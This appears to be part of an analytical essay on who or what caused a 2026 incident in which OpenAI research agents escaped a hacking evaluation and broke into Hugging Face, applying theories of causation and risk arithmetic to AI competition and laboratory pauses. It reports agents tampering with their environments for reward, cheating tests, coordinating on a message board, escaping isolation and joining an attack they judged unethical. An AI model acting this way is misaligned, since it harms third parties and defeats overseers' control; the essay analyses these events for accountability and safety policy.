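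Engadget notes that some agents objected to certain steps on ethical grounds, and that others then carried on without them. These agents were in the same environment, so the difference lay in their conduct. However, the refusals did not stop the attack, because one agent's restraint does little when many others continue.

OpenAI traces the agents' habits partly to their training. In some training tasks the proper tools didn't work, and agents that got round the problem by tampering with their environment still received a reward. The tampering became more common during at least one of the training runs behind the research model. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) calls this the most uncomfortable finding in OpenAI's report. Naming misalignment as the cause need not excuse the company, because OpenAI had rewarded the behaviour it later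 called misaligned.

The barrier and the agents' conduct may not have been independent causes. OpenAI says that the research agents that set up a message board in July had trained while earlier agents had an improvised board and a way onto the internet. The failure of isolation in May may therefore have helped to produce the misaligned behaviour that defeated the repaired barrier in July.

### A rare combination or a common fault

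OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed with the tone of OpenAI's whole report and wrote that the company wrongly thinks its problem is "mostly prosaic". He also complained that the report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of OpenAI's employees' reasoning, which makes it hard to judge how either reached their decisions.

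Part of this disagreement is about frequency. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. OpenAI says that cheating on tests occurs in all current frontier models. The exact combination of events in July 2026 may still have been rare, even if each event was common on its own.

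The choice of cause affects what people will want to fix. If cheating is normal and the combination of circumstances was unusual, the psychology of causal selection predicts that people will name the combination, and a company can prevent a repeat by removing the impossible tasks or the message board. If the disposition to cheat is what matters, agents will act on it in other unusual circumstances. The 44 incidents favour the second reading, although many may have been minor.

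### The decision to remove safeguards

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to talk of an agent acting on its own. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability.

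OpenAI says its customer safeguards would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think these filters would likely have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though finding out was not part of their job. But the filters would also have blocked the test. Anyone who names the removal of the filters as the cause therefore has to explain what OpenAI should have done instead, such as testing less dangerous skills or building a much stronger barrier first.

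The same kinds of safeguard can also hinder defenders. IAPS notes that restrictions on leading commercial models hampered Hugging Face's response, and KTVU reports that the company used a Chinese model instead. IAPS therefore recommends giving defenders better access to powerful models.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told KTVU that the AI had done the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". His view and Cools's can both be true. Shea-Blymyer is comparing the attack with other uses of AI in hacking, where a person usually gives more of the directions, while Cools is comparing the tested models with the ones customers use, which differ partly in their safeguards.

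Cools went further when he said that the system "followed specific instructions based on the prompt". There is evidence against this, published a month later. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was instructed to use one particular flaw and warned that it would fail the task if it did anything else.

### Sixty-four days of management

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the incident to a series of decisions at OpenAI over the 64 days from 26 May to 29 July. They object to words like "rogue" and "misaligned" because they think an investigation that begins with the model's behaviour may supply the company with a defence. In their article and a longer report published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they propose the term "AI model hazards" for ordinary safeguard failures for which a company can be held accountable.

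OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. But the evidence that another choice would have prevented the break-in is stronger for some decisions than for others.

The best-supported cause is the decision to restart the evaluations on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues traced the attack to runs that began on or after that date, so without the restart these agents would not have broken into Hugging Face that week. The decision also broke a plausible norm that a company should not resume a dangerous test two days after discovering that the agents have taken over part of its network. OpenAI could answer that it had repaired the damage first. It also says that those leading the response did not understand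 at the time what the message board was for.

The decision on 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it may have been. If staff had stopped that run, they would probably have looked for the gap, closed it and started again. OpenAI did this a week later, and the agents still got out. Stopping the run would have helped only if it had led someone to investigate the messages or keep the evaluations off for longer.

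The stakes may have been higher in May, because OpenAI could still have changed what the research model learned. Mowshowitz says that staff who saw the message board in late May decided not to interfere or tell their superiors. OpenAI's report confirms that a team saw the board, but not that anyone made a deliberate decision about it. Nobody knows how the model would have turned out if OpenAI had intervened, and testing this would be difficult now that even the company's own researchers have no access to the model.

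OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system, which checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert would not have been enough by itself, since a tool did raise one on 27 June and people let the run continue. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule addresses the decision whether to continue after an alert, and the company's new incident-response plan also specifies who may stop a test. In practice, OpenAI accepts some of Nguyen and colleagues' diagnosis, though in milder words.

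Other critics appealed to OpenAI's published promises. On 25 July, Fortune (2026) quoted AI safety experts who thought the models had reached the risk level that OpenAI's policy calls "critical", at which the company had pledged to pause development. The pledge is a clear norm of OpenAI's own. However, the experts inferred the risk level from the hack itself. To argue that the broken pledge was a cause of the hack, they would need to show that OpenAI had enough evidence of critical risk before 11 July, perhaps from the takeover it found on 5 July.

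### Competition

Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, was one of the few to name competition as a cause. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, he says that models pursue their goals by any means unless someone trains them not to, and that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. This implies that OpenAI would have had better controls, or waited longer in July, if its rivals had been required to do the same.

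This may well be true, but there is little public evidence for it. OpenAI's report does not discuss rivals or deadlines, and it doesn't explain why the evaluations had to restart so soon. As with the Uber crash, a structural explanation needs evidence about how managers set their schedule. Internal messages from the first week of July might provide it.

The five views assume different comparisons or norms, and they lead to different remedies:

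| Named cause | Comparison or norm behind it | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Failed isolation | A test environment with several independent barriers | Stronger barriers and faster ways to shut a test down |
| Misaligned agents | Agents that give up on an impossible task or report it | Better training, and research into why agents cheat |
| Safeguards switched off | The same models as customers use them | More safeguards during research |
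| Management decisions | A company that acts on its first warning | Investigation of the people in charge, and liability |
| Competition | A market in which caution does not cost a company its place | Rules that bind every developer |

The causes in the table are compatible. The break-in needed agents willing to attack, a way for them to get out, and people who kept the test running. Competition may have influenced those people.

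### What METR was not asked

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the attack, and OpenAI chose the dates. Six of the questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed.

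The test's unsolvable tasks contributed to the incident, according to Wijk and colleagues. They report that the test's creators think 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way, and that agents facing such a task search widely for ways to cheat. This explanation favors OpenAI somewhat, since outsiders wrote the test. But OpenAI chose to use it, and could have warned its agents that some tasks might have no solution.

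The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also left out how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how much damage was done, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies. The warnings in May fell outside the dates the agreement covered.

In Mackie's terms, these limits put the company's decisions into the causal field. Wijk and colleagues could name the agents' reasoning or the impossible tasks as causes, but not a manager's choice to restart the test, although they record that choice. The absence of management decisions from their list of causes is therefore no evidence that management did well. A newspaper reader could easily mistake a report about the agents' behaviour for a finding that this behaviour was the cause.

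The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to sift most of the records, and they warn that it may have described the agents too charitably. Shortly before this investigation began, METR had argued that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and be able to run the models and examine their training data. Such access would have let the investigators test claims about training, which are now supported only by OpenAI's statements.

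### What the agents wanted and knew

Some of the disagreements are factual. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who had helped to reconstruct the intrusion, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they expected it to help the group. Their evidence is better on this point because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had mainly the traces left on its servers. Nguyen and colleagues would object to saying that an agent knows anything, but the written reasoning still shows that a clearer statement of the task's limits would probably not have been enough to prevent the attack.

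Accounts of the agents' motive differ too. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours the agents had found a shortcut to answers that would pass, but they believed the scorer would read their records and catch them. OpenAI was not running such a check.

If that is right, the agents' false belief was a condition of the break-in. If they had known that nobody was checking, they might have submitted their dishonest answers without breaking into Hugging Face. Yet it would be odd to call the false belief the cause, and worse to correct it as a remedy, because agents that cheated quietly would still have spoiled the test and OpenAI would have had less reason to notice what they were willing to do.

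### Whether OpenAI could have controlled the agents

The sharpest factual conflict is over control. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the incident, that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to control them. "Control" covers at least three abilities here, and the evidence differs for each.

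OpenAI could certainly stop the agents. It suspended evaluations in early July and ended ExploitGym on 20 July, but took another nine days to find the last copy of the research model. In this sense Nguyen and colleagues are right, and it is natural to name the company's delay as a cause.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI could have kept the agents contained while they ran. The company tried in the first week of July and failed. Its new barriers may be much better, but the failed repair is some evidence that ordinary competence would not have been enough.

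Aligning the agents so that they don't try to exceed their bounds is harder still. OpenAI's experiment suggests that reductions of more than a hundredfold are possible. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to the attack, about seven agents would have joined it instead of 700. Seven might have been too few, since Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even long-running single agents probably could not have reached. But some agents would still have joined, so the experiment doesn't refute CNAS's point that nobody can yet reliably align such systems.

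The two sides are partly talking about different abilities: aligning agents and switching them off. A company that can't reliably align its agents but can switch them off has more reason to act on an early warning. If CNAS's claim is true, it strengthens the case against the managers who let the tests continue, provided they knew about the danger.

Finding out what they knew is a job for investigators who can demand documents. When Nguyen and colleagues wrote on 3 November, the incident was being investigated by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Nguyen and colleagues also say that OpenAI had fired three researchers who raised alarms about its internal processes. Those researchers, the staff on call on 27 June and whoever approved the restart on 7 July could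 give investigators information that is not in any record of the agents' reasoning.

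## Whether the disaster would have happened anyway

If OpenAI had not restarted its tests on 7 July, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face that week. Someone who blames misalignment or competition can accept this and add that, sooner or later, some company's agents would have broken into somebody's systems. People who blame a manager's decision usually doubt the second claim. The two sides disagree largely about facts, but they first have to agree whether "it" in "it would have happened anyway" means this break-in or any similar one.

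### Two rocks and one bottle

Billy and Suzy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Philosophers call this pre-emption because one cause produces the effect before a back-up can.

Suzy broke the bottle, but her throw fails the but-for test because the bottle would have broken without it. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther call such cases redundant causation, because more than one event would have been enough for the effect.

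Lewis's 1973 theory also counts chains of dependence as causation, which helps with some cases. Suppose Billy waits to see whether Suzy throws, and puts his rock down once hers is in the air. From then on the bottle will break only if her rock hits it, and her rock is in the air only because she threw it, so a chain links her throw to the breaking. The usual story has no such chain, because Billy's rock is in the air too. In *Causation As Influence* (2000), Lewis pointed out that in cases like this the effect itself cuts off the back-up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about how his theory handled pre-emption led him to revise it fairly radically.

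The revised theory looks at how changes to the cause would have changed the effect. Jovanovic (2025) explains in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation* that if Suzy had thrown earlier or at a different angle, the bottle would have broken earlier or the glass would have scattered differently. A slightly different throw from Billy would not have changed how the bottle broke. Mackie's analysis also identifies Suzy's throw as the cause, because Billy's throw belongs to a set of conditions that includes an intact bottle when his rock arrives, and that condition was not met.

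### Two laboratories

Suppose two AI laboratories, Ash and Birch, are racing each other. In March, Ash releases a system with a hidden fault, and the system causes a catastrophe that kills thousands. Birch had planned to release a system with the same fault in May, but cancels the release after the catastrophe. Ash is in Suzy's position and Birch is in Billy's.

Whether Ash's release made a difference depends on how we describe the effect:

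| Change | This catastrophe, in March | Some such catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ash does not release its system | Does not happen | Still happens |
| Birch does not plan a release | Still happens | Still happens |
| Someone removes the fault from both systems | Does not happen | Does not happen, as far as these two laboratories are concerned |

McDonnell (2015), in *Transitivity and Proportionality in Causation*, argues that how we individuate events, or decide what counts as the same event, helps explain why causal talk varies with context. He thinks it may also help with cases like Suzy and Billy. Both descriptions of the effect are legitimate here. The families of people who died in March want to know why those people died, and learning that others would have died in May doesn't answer their question. A government planning for the next ten years has good reason to ask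 whether a catastrophe would have happened anyway.

The effect can be described too broadly or too narrowly. If it is "some disaster within a thousand years", hardly anything people do now will make a difference to it, and a murderer could likewise say he made no difference because his victim would have died eventually. If it is a bottle shattering with every splinter of glass in an exact position, a breeze that moved one splinter counts as a cause.

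To say that the catastrophe would have happened anyway, Ash also needs evidence that Birch would have kept to its plan, that Birch's engineers would have missed the fault during the two extra months, and that the fault would have done as much damage in Birch's system as in Ash's. A bottle breaks in much the same way whoever hits it, but two companies may have different customers, and perhaps only one of them supplies a power grid operator.

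### What the doctor writes and what the health officer says

When there are several back-up causes, it makes sense to look for what they have in common. Woodward gives the example of a malnourished patient who dies of an infection. Malnutrition may not kill by itself, but it often kills in combination with any one of many opportunistic infections. Suppose that this patient caught pneumonia, and that the death required both the malnutrition and the pneumonia. A well-fed patient would probably have survived the pneumonia and most of the other infections, whereas a malnourished patient who avoided pneumonia would still have been in danger from all the others.

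Woodward calls a cause robustly sufficient to the extent that it produces the same effect across a range of other conditions. A cause that works only in special conditions is less robust but still a cause. Robustness does not depend on how common the cause is. Malnutrition could be a robust cause of death in a country where it is rare, as long as infections are common there. The strength measure of Icard and colleagues does depend on frequency, and it gives the infection a higher score where malnutrition is more common than any particular infection.

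The doctor who fills in the death certificate will very probably name the infection, because he has to explain one death on one day. Someone who works in public health is more likely to name malnutrition, because she wants fewer deaths next year. The families and the government differ in a similar way. Woodward thinks there is a good case for selecting malnutrition, although he knows of no experiment that tests which of the two people choose.

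In the AI case, individual laboratories and their blunders correspond to the infections. Competition corresponds to malnutrition if hurried laboratories would have had a disaster through one blunder or another, and unhurried ones would mostly have avoided it. Misalignment corresponds to malnutrition if systems built with present methods would have got out of control one way or another, and hurry affects only when. Both correspond to it if every route to disaster requires a misaligned system and a hurried developer, as the first route in the grid case did. Removing either would then protect every laboratory, and people could choose between them by asking which is easier to remove.

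However, misalignment may be more like infection in general than like malnutrition. All of Woodward's patients die of some infection, but there is no single infection to cure. If every company's systems have the same fault because they are trained in the same way, one remedy could work for all of them. If the systems misbehave for different reasons at each company, "misalignment" is a name for many faults, and researchers may have to correct them one at a time. The same doubt applies to competition, since one laboratory may hurry because of a rival and another because its founder is impatient.

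### Five laboratories

Suppose that five laboratories each spend ten years developing very capable systems. Over that period, each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it hurries and a 2% chance if it does not, and their chances are independent. If all five hurry, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If one laboratory closes and the other four carry on as before, it is

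1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

If all five stay open but stop hurrying, it is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

Removing the hurry lowers the risk by 31 percentage points, while closing a laboratory lowers it by 7. If competition is the reason for the hurry, then competition corresponds to malnutrition in this example.

The result depends on the assumption that an unhurried laboratory is much safer. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, is more pessimistic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. He does not think that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align an AI system far more capable than people. To represent misalignment that persists without hurry, suppose that an unhurried laboratory has a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe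 instead of 2%:

| What changes | Chance of a catastrophe if slowing down fixes most faults | Chance if most faults persist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 41% |
| One laboratory slows down alone | 36% | 40% |
| One laboratory closes | 34% | 34% |
| All five slow down | 10% | 38% |
| All five stay hurried but have a reliable way to align their systems | 5% | 5% |

Slowing all five laboratories does far more good than closing one in the first column, but less in the second. The last row assumes that an aligned system still has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in some other way, such as misuse. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that even a careful developer would fail, each laboratory's chance of causing a catastrophe is close to 100% whether or not it hurries, and only closing all five would help.

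A reliable way to align systems is the best measure in both columns, but this does not make it the best policy, because nobody can order researchers to discover one by next year, while a government could order five laboratories to slow down.

The numbers can also be used to test the excuse that a catastrophe would have happened anyway. If one of the five hurried laboratories has caused a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of the other four would have done so within the ten years is 34%, so the excuse would be false about two times in three. Each of the other four would need a risk of about 16% for the excuse to be more likely true than false.

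### Whether laboratories add to the risk or replace one another

The calculation assumes that the five laboratories' risks are independent. If they all use the same training method, which either works everywhere or fails everywhere, each still has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the chance that at least one of them does is also 10%. Closing one laboratory would then not reduce the risk, because the other four would still fail if the method failed.

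The calculation also assumes that closing one laboratory doesn't change how the others behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the AI company Anthropic induces other companies to race by racing itself. If closing one laboratory allowed the other four to relax a little, so that each had an 8% chance, the total would fall to 28% instead of 34%. But the four might rush to win the closed laboratory's customers. If that raised each one's chance to a little over 12%, the total would be back at 41%.

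Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that his company lowers the overall risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the risk depends on people's choices, rather than on a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and that a careful company can set an example its rivals then have to follow. If so, closing Anthropic would make its rivals more dangerous.

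RogerDearnaley makes another argument for the same conclusion in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagines a developer who thinks things have about an 80% chance of going right in its own hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's. He says stopping alone is a bad bet for that developer because it would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%.

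His reasoning works if only one laboratory's system matters, perhaps because the first very capable system determines what all later ones can do. In that case the laboratories are like Suzy and Billy, and a careful one that withdraws gives up its place to a careless one. In the five-laboratory example every system matters, so a careful laboratory that joins the race adds its own risk to everyone else's. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous each laboratory is and still disagree about whether the world would be safer without a particular laboratory.

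### Similar incidents at several companies

Some events of 2026 bear on these assumptions. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* against dismissing the Hugging Face intrusion as one company's failure. He said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. METR's list of 44 incidents involving major developers' agents supports this claim. The claim helps his case for limits on every company, but he had little to gain from admitting that Anthropic had such incidents too.

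If such incidents happen at several companies, OpenAI's decision to restart its tests cannot explain all of them. It may still explain why the worst one happened at OpenAI. To explain the incidents in general, we should look for something the companies have in common, but they have a lot in common. They train their systems in similar ways, compete for the same customers and test whether their agents can break into computers.

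AI companies may also share suppliers. If two companies hired the same outside firm to run their security tests, one mistake in the firm's setup could have let both companies' agents onto the internet. Anyone counting incidents would need to know who ran each test, because two incidents from one faulty setup are weaker evidence about the industry than two that arose separately.

We cannot distinguish between causes that all the companies share by comparing the companies. We would need cases where one cause is present without the other, such as a laboratory that trains its agents in the usual way but has no rivals, or one that faces the usual competition but trains its agents differently. If agents at the laboratory without rivals broke out of their tests just as often, that would count against competition as the main cause.

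### Two companies slow down

If competition makes laboratories hurry, they should find it hard to slow down alone, and they have apparently agreed that they do. Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*, a Ukrainian report based on the Associated Press, describes a lawsuit in which users of four companies' AI models cite a joint statement from July 2026. In it, leading laboratories said that strong competitive pressure prevents any of them from slowing development on its own. Fudan University summarises a report that makes a similar argument: a laboratory that pauses alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

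Two companies then slowed down. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its own safety standards.

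On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new model that "advances the frontier" in research on making later models more capable.

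These pauses are evidence that companies can slow down despite competition. But OpenAI paused a few weeks after a public embarrassment, when carrying on as before would also have harmed the company. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even so, a company with a three-month lead can lose six weeks and remain ahead. Competition may therefore allow short delays but prevent longer ones. If a company paused for long enough to lose its lead, that would be much stronger evidence that competition does not determine what companies do.

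Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic released new models on 9 November. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which makes up for part of the delay. It also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related tasks.

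### What the rivals did

If competition drives the hurry, rivals should take advantage when one company pauses. On 18 November, twelve days before Amodei's announcement, Google released a new model, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. Google could have read about the delay in Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, but it could hardly have developed a new model in three weeks. The release is therefore weak evidence of how Google responded to the delay.

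Product launches are poor evidence of a response. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists launches by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in early October, a few weeks after their heads had endorsed a slowdown. The companies must have prepared most of those products earlier. The launches show that endorsing a slowdown did not stop these companies from selling new products, but not whether any of them sped up or slowed down the training of later models. Even a rival that was "flooring the gas" while OpenAI paused might have planned to do so all along.

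Smaller companies have openly opposed a general slowdown. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He says a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Companies like his have a reason to keep going while the leaders pause, since a six-week pause could close almost a quarter of the six-month gap. In the five-laboratory example, if two laboratories slow down and three do not, the risk falls to about 30%, which is still much closer to 41% than to 10%.

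Anthropic's promises are ambiguous. According to Tech Trenches, the company pledged in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. The November delay has no such condition and lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with its security and alignment. Anthropic may have set the June condition because it really was afraid of falling behind, or because it wanted a promise it would never have to keep. The blogger interpreted it the second way.

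Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first argument concerns rivals. If he means all three, Anthropic would keep developing AI even if it had no competitors, though perhaps more slowly.

### What would settle the matter

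To choose between the columns of the table, we need to know how much safer a laboratory's systems become when it stops hurrying. One way to find out would be to test its systems for misaligned behaviour before and after a long pause, using tests it has not used in training. If the behaviour became much rarer, hurry would be the better candidate for the role of malnutrition, and if it hardly changed, misalignment would be.

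It would also help to know how rivals respond to a pause, which their internal plans might show, though their launches do not. If several companies moved up their training runs soon after hearing that another had paused, and gave the pause as their reason, the case for naming competition as the cause would be much stronger than it is now.

Some people may soon have the necessary access. In September, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, and by November he said they had begun. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators at both companies could check whether a pause was real and compare the two companies' agents on the same tests.

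Their results would be easiest to interpret if the agents improved a great deal. If the agents did not improve in six weeks, Lifland could reply that he had expected the work to take years. Even a good result would need checking, because models have become better at telling tests from real use and might behave well only during tests. Either result would concern the systems of 2026, which may be a poor guide to systems capable enough to cause the catastrophe.
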